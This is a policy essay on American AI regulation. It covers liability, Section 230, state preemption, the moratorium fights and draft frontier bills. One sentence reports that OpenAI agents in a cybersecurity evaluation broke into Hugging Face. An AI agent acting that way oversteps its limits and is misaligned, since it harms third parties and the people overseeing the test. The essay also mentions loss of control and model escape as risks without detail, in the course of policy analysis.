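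David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, is blunter. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears of harm from AI were overblown and "becoming a panic".

However, if nobody can foresee the harms of a technology, nobody can know that they will be small. Optimists also make bad forecasts. Magaziner predicted that the internet would make censorship "effectively impossible", as R Street concedes. Uncertainty by itself favours waiting only if mistakes are easy to fix, so this premise depends heavily on the next one.

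The argument from speed has a similar weakness. Magaziner said that governments move too slowly to write good rules for a fast technology, which scholars later named the pacing problem. But a legislature that is too slow to write a sound rule before a harm will probably also be slow afterwards, when the technology has moved on again. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, starts from the same mismatch in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello, but he asks for regulation.

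People have already identified some of the harms in dispute. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Sacks is aware of all these dangers but disagrees with Amodei about how likely they are, and testing could narrow that disagreement.

A recent discovery supports both sides. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Few legislators could have written a rule about this attack in advance, which is Thierer's point. Yet Anthropic knew about it before releasing the models, so a general duty to look for and report dangerous abilities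 could have caught it. The premise is a strong argument against rules that prescribe how to build a technology, but a much weaker one against rules that require developers to test what they have built.

### Whether society can correct the harms afterwards

Suppose a shopping site's faulty checkout charges 10,000 customers twice. The customers notice within days. Their bank statements show what each lost, the site has a name and an address, and refunds undo nearly all the harm. An engineer fixes the code in an afternoon. Inspecting every shopping site before launch would have cost far more than the fault did.

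Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to attack the computers of several hundred hospitals. Investigators may never learn which model the group used, or whether it made much difference. The losses could exceed everything the developer owns, and a refund can't help a patient who died because a ward had lost its records. The developer can cut off the group's access to a closed model, but not to one it has downloaded. Harm can also occur before a product is launched. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the previous month.

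Correction afterwards therefore works only if someone notices the harm and traces it to its cause, the responsible party can pay, and money can make up for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only in proportion to what they expect to pay.

If a disaster has a yearly probability *p* and would do harm *H*, society's expected yearly loss is *p* × *H*. A developer can't lose more than its total assets, *A*, so when *H* is larger than *A*, its own expected loss is only *p* × *A*. For example, if a developer worth $5 billion runs a 1 percent yearly risk of causing a $100 billion disaster, removing that risk is worth $1 billion a year to society but only $50 million a year to the developer. A rational company would therefore leave many worthwhile precautions undone. It would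 do even less if it thought victims could never trace the harm to its model.

Shavell also gave reasons to prefer lawsuits. A company usually knows its own product better than a regulator does, and regulation imposes costs on every firm, including the many that would never have caused harm. He concluded that a mixture of lawsuits and regulation is often best. Compulsory insurance can also help cover damages that a company could not pay itself, if insurers will offer it. The largest AI companies can now pay damages that would have ruined them a few years ago.

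Thierer's strongest reply is that delay also does permanent harm. If a rule holds back a medical tool for two years, the people it would have saved in that time die. Amodei himself gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who appeals to irreversible harm therefore has to count the harm from delay as well.

But the comparison then depends on how long the delay is and how bad the disaster would be. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days at one stage of frontier development, far shorter than the years a new drug spends in trials. Most AI products are also closer to the shopping site than to the hospital attack. A translation program that garbles a menu needs no prior approval, and regulators can reasonably wait for evidence of harm before acting. Problems arise when people treat "AI" as a single product with a single level of risk.

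### Whether existing law covers the harms

Fraud committed with AI is still illegal, and an employer who uses a biased hiring program can break the same civil-rights law as one who employs a biased manager. Thierer told the House subcommittee that the federal government already has 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 departments. Many of these departments can recall products or punish deceptive business practices, and courts can deal with harms that nobody predicted. He noted that America has never had a "Federal Computer Commission" but has still regulated what people do with computers. Existing regulators also know their fields, so an aviation regulator understands aircraft better than a general AI agency would.

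Relying on existing law is not always the same as permissionless innovation, though, because some existing law requires permission. A company may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell AI software that diagnoses cancer, and a sector-by-sector approach would leave that requirement in place. Thierer is aware of this and suspects that some agencies already regulate AI too much.

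Regulation by sector leaves gaps for general-purpose models. Agencies mostly govern particular uses, such as lending or driving, but one of these models may have thousands of uses and is not tied to any one of them during training. Existing law makes it a crime to break into a hospital's network, for example, but that law does not require the company that trained the attacker's model to test whether the model could help with such a crime, or to tell anyone what it found.

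AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at frontier developers. These laws impose duties that older laws against fraud or discrimination never did, though they don't prove that the gap was real, since a legislature can pass a needless law.

Thierer (2024) offered a sensible answer to this in June 2024, when he proposed to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress that every federal department review how its existing rules apply to AI, after which Congress could close any gaps with "targeted remedies". Officials could then check the premise instead of assuming it. But he also wanted a temporary moratorium on new AI rules, and he listed new "liability schemes" among the things it should stop. If the review found that victims of AI had nobody to sue, the moratorium would leave that gap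 in place while it lasted.

Sacks puts more weight on lawsuits. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports Sacks's view that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. She points out that Europe has taken up the idea, with strict liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. American courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product, so nobody yet knows what rules AI companies would face if AI were left to existing law.

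### Why the American internet succeeded

The success itself is not in doubt. Thierer told Congress in 2024 that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American, and that it was hard to name a European one. According to official figures that he cites, the digital economy produced $2.41 trillion of value in 2021, about a tenth of the US economy. (The official definition is broad. It includes telecommunications, which Thierer regards as badly over-regulated.)

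He credits three decisions of the 1990s. The Clinton administration opened the internet to commerce, Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, and the 1997 framework then signaled to investors that heavy regulation was not coming. Of the three, Section 230 most clearly changed what a company could safely do.

Before Section 230 passed, an online service that moderated its message boards ran a legal risk. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its boards and so resembled a publisher. A service that removed nothing was safer. Section 230 ended this perverse result by providing that websites are generally not treated as the publishers of what their users write, whether or not they moderate, with exceptions that include federal crimes and copyright. A site with millions of posts a day cannot have a lawyer read each one,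 so it is hard to see how YouTube or Wikipedia could have grown in their present form without some such protection.

This is good evidence that limiting the law's reach can help an industry, but it fits poorly with Thierer's wider argument that society can let companies launch freely because the courts will deal with harms later. Section 230 took a large class of harms away from the courts. A newspaper can be sued for printing a libellous letter, whereas Section 230 would protect a website hosting the same letter. If Section 230 was the linchpin of the internet's growth, as Thierer believes, then that growth depended on protection from liability as well as freedom to launch. It therefore tells us little about how an industry would fare with only the freedom to launch. AI companies may well lack the protection, because Section 230 shields a site from liability for other people's words, and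 it is not obvious that a chatbot's answer counts as someone else's.

The dates also complicate the claim that the framework produced American success. Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started before Section 230 became law, and the framework came later still. Congress had allowed the publicly funded research network to carry commercial traffic in 1992, before Clinton took office. A defender can reply that the policies of 1996 and 1997 protected an existing freedom when governments were considering taking it away. This is plausible, and the indecency ban in the same act as Section 230 shows that the threat was real, but it means the framework protected American success more than it caused it.

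Public money came first, as Barbrook and Cameron stressed and the administration acknowledged. It paid for software as well as cables and protocols. Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that led to Netscape, at a University of Illinois supercomputing centre funded by federal research money.

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran nearly the whole American telephone network and forbade customers to attach equipment made by anyone else. The FCC overruled the company in 1968 in a case about the Carterfone, a device that connected a two-way radio to a telephone line. It ruled that customers could attach their own devices if these did not harm the network. Rules in the 1970s turned this into a general right to plug in any equipment that met a technical standard, which let independent manufacturers sell modems to the public.

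In 1980, as part of the Computer Inquiries, a series of proceedings that began in 1966, the FCC distinguished "basic" service, which only carried a signal, from "enhanced" service, which processed the data on the way. It left enhanced services unregulated, but it regulated the telephone companies strictly and made them sell basic transmission to rival data services on the same terms they gave their own. The FCC later exempted the data services from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. As a result, an American in 1995 could usually reach an internet provider through an ordinary local call at a flat rate, and anyone with a rack of modems could set up as a provider.

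Under these rules, internet providers were free to start without a licence, as Thierer says, and the FCC deserves credit for leaving them alone. But they were also free because the FCC had denied AT&T the power to refuse them. A private monopoly can require permission just as a government can, and here regulation removed that requirement. Magaziner's colleagues evidently understood this, since their framework called for open access to networks on non-discriminatory terms, enforced by an independent regulator.

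Thierer would answer that government had helped to create the telephone monopoly, so the later rules only repaired an earlier mistake. He makes that general complaint about telephone regulation, and he is largely right about the history. Still, the government regulated the carriers and freed everyone who used them, which is different from staying out.

Europe is supposed to supply the comparison. Thierer argues that it chose heavy regulation and got few digital companies in return. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes this in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She attributes Europe's lag to four other causes:

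- The single market is still incomplete, so a start-up that wants to grow meets different laws and languages at each border.
- Capital markets are shallow, and risky young firms struggle to raise the sums available in California.
- Bankruptcy law and business culture punish failure harshly, which discourages people from trying.
- Europe attracts fewer talented immigrants, who have founded many of America's leading technology companies.

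Google, Amazon and Facebook had beaten their European rivals long before the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. The EU's acts on digital markets, online platforms and AI came later still. Europe also gave websites a limited shield from liability for users' content in 2000, so the contrast in the early years was smaller than Thierer suggests.

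Bradford's critics can fairly reply that Europe was regulating well before 2018. It had a strict data-protection directive in 1995, which already worried the Clinton administration in 1997. Some of the other causes Bradford lists, such as harsh bankruptcy codes and 27 sets of national business rules, are also regulation, though of a different kind. A free-market economist could accept her whole list and see it as support for their own view.

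The remaining reply is that researchers have measured losses from digital rules directly. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues found that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the vanished apps may have been the sort that a privacy law ought to remove, but such a large fall in new launches is hard to dismiss.

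Bradford therefore has the better explanation of why the giants arose in the United States, while her critics have shown that regulation can reduce the number of newcomers. China complicates both accounts because it produced Alibaba and Tencent under severe censorship, though barriers also kept American rivals out. Thierer himself names China as the main competitor in AI. The internet's history shows that light regulation was compatible with enormous success, but there are too few countries, with too many differences between them, to show that it was the decisive cause.

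### Whether advance rules entrench large firms

Compliance often has a fixed cost, which falls hardest on small companies. If a law requires audits costing $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million would spend a quarter. A large firm may therefore welcome a rule that it can afford and its challengers can't, which is how regulatory capture would work.

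Thierer draws several examples from broadcasting. In the 1950s the FCC allocated television licences in a way that favoured local stations, and DuMont, a would-be fourth national network, could not get enough of them to survive. Viewers did not get a fourth network until Fox, about thirty years later. Broadcasters later lobbied against cable and satellite television, and in the 2000s radio stations tried to stop satellite radio from offering competing services.

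Research on the GDPR supports the same conclusion. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 websites used. The sites' use of vendors for EU residents fell 15 percent in the week after enforcement began. Websites tended to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration rose 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising.

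The current fight is over Amodei's (2026) plan for frontier AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop its successor. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases, but he rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

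Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly when a lab's product is a single family of models (quoted by VandeHei and Allen). He said it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now make for themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a cold reception outside Anthropic, but rival labs were more receptive than that. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Brockman is a founding donor to the super PAC network that campaigns for light regulation.

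Amodei aimed his proposals at frontier companies, so whether Sacks is right about small models depends on how "frontier" is defined. Sacks had made a more precise complaint in October about a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the draft counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Sacks warned that the threshold would eventually take in most of Silicon Valley.

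A rough calculation shows why he might worry. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and training keeps it 40 percent busy, reaching 10²⁵ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $14 million. A well-funded start-up could pay this, and the price will fall as chips improve while the statutory threshold stays the same. But this objection applies only to the specific threshold. Congress could raise it regularly or add a test of size, as California did when it limited the heavier duties in its frontier law to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Exempting small firms removes most of the fixed-cost problem.

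Other critics objected that the same draft bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now, and that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates were described as "viscerally angry" and that the company promised to revise the text. Some critics therefore think Anthropic wants strict rules to crush small rivals, while others think it wants weak rules to escape strict ones. These accounts can't both be the whole truth about one draft, although a company could well prefer rules that are strict for newcomers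 and lenient for itself.

The company's conduct is mixed evidence of its motive. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. These are real sacrifices for a company in a race. But 14 days is much less than 60, and a law that slows every company can benefit whichever one is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Anthropic was winning.

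Karpf still favours regulation, and concludes that the industry shouldn't be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants AI rules but doesn't want to leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI. Suspicion of capture leads these writers to ask who drafts the law but leads Sacks to oppose it, so the suspicion alone can't settle whether to regulate AI.

A lack of advance rules also does not keep markets open. The internet had very few such rules, yet a handful of companies came to dominate search, online retail and social networking. Training a frontier model already costs far more than any audit Congress is likely to demand, so start-ups at the frontier face a high financial barrier even without regulation. The capture argument is strongest for companies that adapt or train smaller models on modest budgets.

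A threshold high enough to exempt every start-up, however, may also exempt some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Lowering the threshold enough to cover those models will put the fixed costs back on the start-ups.

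## Moratoriums and federal preemption of state AI laws

Even if Congress accepted the whole case for light regulation, the fifty state legislatures could still reject it. Congress can stop them through preemption, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. It often does this by writing a federal rule to replace the state ones. A moratorium is a cruder form of preemption that suspends the states' power to regulate for a set time and need not replace their rules. Opponents of state AI laws have tried both approaches, and they often cite a tax law as precedent.

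### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

In the late 1990s, some states had begun to tax the monthly fees that people paid internet providers. Congress feared a patchwork of "unpredictable and overly burdensome" internet taxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021). The Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) therefore barred state and local governments from taxing internet access and from placing "multiple or discriminatory taxes" on online commerce. A tax was multiple if two states charged it on the same sale without crediting each other's tax, and discriminatory if online buyers paid more than offline buyers. A state could still tax a novel ordered from a bookshop's website, as long as the rate was the same as in the shop.

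The act did not otherwise limit the states' taxing power, and the 13 states that already taxed internet access could continue to do so. It protected an internet provider only if the provider offered customers software to screen out material harmful to minors. A 19-member commission, eight of them from state and local government, had 18 months to study internet taxation and report back.

Congress wrote the ban to last three years from 1 October 1998. It extended the ban eight times and made it permanent in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016). The last of the older state taxes had to end by 30 June 2020. By one estimate, the ban costs state and local governments up to $6.5 billion a year, on the generous assumption that all of them would otherwise charge their full sales tax.

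### From a tax ban to an AI moratorium

In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" moratorium for AI in an article for the R Street Institute. He named the 1998 act as a possible template, along with a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. His moratorium would have applied to the federal government as well as the states, but exempted some areas that states traditionally regulate, such as education, insurance and law enforcement.

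A year later House Republicans put a moratorium into their budget bill that would bar states from enforcing certain AI laws for ten years. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quotes the text, which covered "any law or regulation" limiting or regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. In an interview included in the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer told a reporter that he had written none of the text, but he praised it as "an ambitious approach". In testimony to a House subcommittee that May, he said the moratorium would work "in a similar fashion" to the 1998 act.

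The House passed its version of the ban. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband grants to make it fit the rules for budget bills. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a 2025 report from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that his wording put at risk $500 million in new money and probably the whole $42.5 billion programme. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to the threat to these grants and some wanted to keep their own states' AI laws. On 30 June Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to cut the ban from ten years to five. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

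Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it, MeriTalk reported, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The count therefore exaggerates the opposition. Even the Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes its defeat to bad drafting and the budget rules, and does not think nearly every senator opposes a ban on state AI laws.

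### The executive order

House Republicans looked for another bill to attach the proposal to that November, and then President Trump acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off part of the broadband funding for any state with "onerous" AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement. Under that statement, existing federal law would implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

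An executive order can send government lawyers to court, but a judge decides whether a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws. By late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a ruling against that view.

Pressure may have achieved more than litigation. Colorado's 2024 law addressed AI discrimination in important decisions about people. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on notifying people. EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. But Polis, a Democrat, had expressed doubts about the original law the day he signed it and had asked Congress to override it,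 so the lawsuits may only have made him act sooner.

Utah is a clearer case. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter. Fiefia then unseated a state senator.

### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft bill. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and the biggest would face audits twice a year. Early reactions were mostly negative. Tech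 Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats within two days, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about advanced AI.

In July the sponsors moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed to limit preemption further with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

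Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would also override some state laws. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but that AI companies could pay them. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) adds that a court order could halt a model for 45 days, and that the draft contained a revenue test of $500 million. The revenue test weakens David Sacks's complaint that the compute threshold would cover much of Silicon Valley, at least if the duties apply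 only to developers that meet both tests.

Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was imprecise, and the revision it promised after the backlash will cover that wording, Stanciuc reported. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices (quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

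| Measure | Limit on the states | Federal duties in exchange | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | No taxes on internet access; no multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce | Providers must offer filtering software | Permanent law |
| Budget-bill moratorium (2025) | No enforcement of most AI laws for ten years, later five | None | Dead |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | None | No court ruling yet |
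| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | No laws targeting model development for three years | Risk disclosure and audits | Source of the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | No new developer duties in three areas | Duties in the same areas | Not passed; Trahan wants stronger state laws to survive |
| Anthropic draft (October 2026) | Some state laws overridden | Outside evaluation; narrow power to block models | Anthropic has promised a revision |

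No federal statute overrides state AI laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January, with Democrats due to control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive this change but thinks the change could bring a federal standard.

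### Whether the tax law is a good precedent

Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, wrote that Congress should preempt AI regulation "like they did internet taxes". The Center for American Progress replies that the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 dealt with one well-defined activity, while the 2025 moratorium would have affected hiring, health care, housing and elections. That is correct, but a narrower moratorium could meet the objection. Other differences between the two measures would be harder to remove by redrafting.

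A state that can't tax internet access can raise the lost money through other taxes, and leaving access untaxed endangers nobody, so the lack of a federal replacement mattered little in 1998. But if a state can't require developers to report dangerous incidents, it has no obvious substitute, because ordinary laws against fraud or negligence mostly apply after somebody has been hurt.

The 1998 act also exempted states that already had a tax, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed. The Senate version dropped an exemption for criminal law, so it could have blocked a Utah statute against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Thierer had proposed a pause on *new* rules, so the moratorium went further than both his proposal and the 1998 act.

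The ban on discriminatory taxes is a better model for AI than the ban on access taxes. An AI version would let a state regulate loan refusals as long as it treated a computer's refusal no more harshly than a banker's. Thierer told the House subcommittee that states could still pass "technology-neutral" rules under a moratorium. Neutrality is a sensible test for lending or hiring, but it works badly for frontier models because it requires something to compare them with. No human employee or older product is much like a model that can help thousands of strangers attack computer networks at once.

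Congress had to amend even the narrow tax ban, because some states taxed broadband over telephone lines by calling it a telecommunications service. It changed the definition of "internet access" in 2004. In 2019 an Illinois court upheld Chicago's 9 percent streaming tax, finding that streaming a film at home was not like playing a jukebox or a pinball machine, which the city taxed differently. "Artificial intelligence" is much harder to define than "internet access". The Center for American Progress thought the AI moratorium's definitions could cover virtually any computational tool.

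The internet tax ban was enacted as a temporary, three-year measure and is now in its twenty-ninth year. Its supporters can fairly take that as a sign that it worked, but a state legislator has reason to doubt that a three-year pause on AI laws would last only three years.

This history also bears on whether a moratorium would get Congress to act. A writer for AEI argued that state laws give Congress an excuse to do nothing, and that a moratorium would remove it. The Center for American Progress expects the reverse, because conflict between jurisdictions often prompts Congress to legislate. Its example is Section 230, which followed contradictory court rulings on websites' liability. The tax ban supports the Center's view, since Congress meant it to help a "fair and uniform taxing scheme" develop but then mostly just renewed it. Events since July 2025 also weakly support that view, because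 the states kept their powers and a bipartisan federal bill appeared within a year.

Pairing a pause on state laws with federal rules answers the most serious objection, that nobody would be regulating at all, but Congress must then choose whether its rules are a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling gives companies one standard but prevents states from correcting it when Congress has set it too low. A floor allows correction but gives up the single standard, and it would also start arguments about which law is "more protective". For example, if federal law required a brief incident report within three days and a state required a thorough one within fifteen, neither law would be clearly stricter.

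### One national market or fifty regulators

The main evidence for a patchwork is the number of bills. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, counted 743 AI bills introduced across the United States in 2024 and more than 900 in the first three months of 2025. By late May the total for 2025 had passed 1,000. He pointed out that the bills define terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "high-risk" inconsistently, and that many also define AI itself differently. Two founders starting a company can't hire the lawyers that a large company would use to sort this out.

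The number of bills overstates the burden, because a company has to obey only the ones that pass. More than 100 of the 900 were pending in New York alone. In November 2025 the Center for American Progress noted that few state protections had come into effect. The burden also depends on whether the same work can satisfy several laws. If 20 states each required a different risk report costing $50,000, a company would pay $1 million. If one thorough report satisfied all 20, it would pay little more than $50,000.

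Thierer has a stronger argument about frontier models. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a strict rule in one large state can become the rule for the country. He calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital, and cites SB 1047, a frontier-model bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have affected people in Ohio, who had not voted for anyone who wrote it. American law sometimes accepts this kind of influence by one state. The Clean Air Act let California set tougher vehicle standards than the federal ones, and more than a dozen states adopted them.

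The two arguments support different laws. A patchwork of state laws hurts start-ups most when they sell hiring or lending tools in many states, but the FRONTIER Act would still let states regulate businesses that use such tools. It would mainly relieve the largest developers, which can best afford to comply with several laws. This kind of preemption may still be justified because a single state shouldn't set national policy, but it does little for start-ups.

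Defenders of state laws reply that the states are the only regulators that have acted. Congress has passed no general AI or privacy law, and the Center for American Progress blames technology companies for opposing privacy bills that would have given them a uniform standard. State laws can also have serious consequences for companies. Illinois has required consent to collect biometric data since 2008, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* notes that the statute led to a $650 million settlement over Facebook's facial recognition.

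The defenders also call the states laboratories, where one state can try a light approach, as Utah has, while another tries strict rules. This is a good argument for state rules on deepfakes in elections or on AI in local courts, because most of the effects stay inside the state. It is weaker for frontier safety, because if California's rule changes a model that everyone uses, no unaffected state is left for comparison. Colorado also rewrote its law before anyone could learn much from it.

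### The split among conservatives

Many conservatives believe that government should regulate less and that power belongs close to the people. These beliefs conflict on AI, because the quickest way to have fewer rules is for the federal government to override state laws.

Cruz favored fewer rules. In 2024 he co-wrote an article praising President Clinton's light touch on the early internet, as Lawfare recounts, and in 2025 he warned that losing the AI race would give China economic dominance for a generation. Americans for Prosperity and other free-market groups supported him. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter to Congress opposing the moratorium, PBS reported. In *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum*, Public Citizen counted 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers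 from both parties among the opponents. Some Democrats, including Polis, endorsed the moratorium.

Some of the objections were constitutional. State advocates have argued since 1998 that even the tax ban infringes state sovereignty. Their argument gained some support in 2018, when the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* that Congress may not order a state legislature to keep sports betting illegal. Scholars disagree about how far the ruling extends. If it is read narrowly, Congress may still give companies a right to be free of certain state laws, and a court might uphold both the tax ban and an AI moratorium on that ground. That defence seems weaker where a moratorium would stop a state from deciding how its own judges use AI.

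Thierer's position is consistent, since he wanted to restrain federal regulators too. But preemption alone does not guarantee light regulation. Blackburn had never objected to overriding the states in principle, but she wanted federal protections for children and privacy first. In March 2026 she released her own broad AI bill. Thierer criticised it, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* treats it as the main rival to the White House plan. National rules could be stricter than the state laws they replace, and Democrats will have the votes to draft them from January.

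## Code as speech: from encryption source code to model weights

Preemption determines whether Congress or the states may regulate AI, but the First Amendment limits both. If publishing a model's weights counts as speech, the First Amendment would limit how California and Congress could regulate it, regardless of any agreement between them.

Most of the precedent for this claim comes from four court cases, three about encryption exports and one about copying DVDs. People often cite these cases as if the judges had decided more than they did.

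### How American courts test limits on speech

A court first asks whether a law burdens speech at all. A safety rule for car brakes does not, so judges will uphold it if it has any rational purpose. If a law does burden speech, whether they uphold it depends largely on the government's reason for it.

A content-based law, such as a ban on leaflets that criticise the army, restricts speech because of what it communicates. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such a law, so the government must prove that it serves a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work. Most laws fail this test. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, restricts speech for some other reason. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to it, a test that governments often pass. The law must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not burden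 substantially more speech than necessary.

A prior restraint stops expression before publication, through a ban or a licence requirement. Courts are especially hostile to it because an official can suppress a work that the public has never seen, and writers may censor themselves to please the official. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case, the Supreme Court set out three safeguards. The restraint must last only for a short, specified time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove the case for suppression. Judges disagree about whether every licensing scheme needs all three.

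### What the four cases decided

Each federal appeals court covers a region called a circuit. Its published rulings bind the trial courts in that region, but judges elsewhere do not have to follow them.

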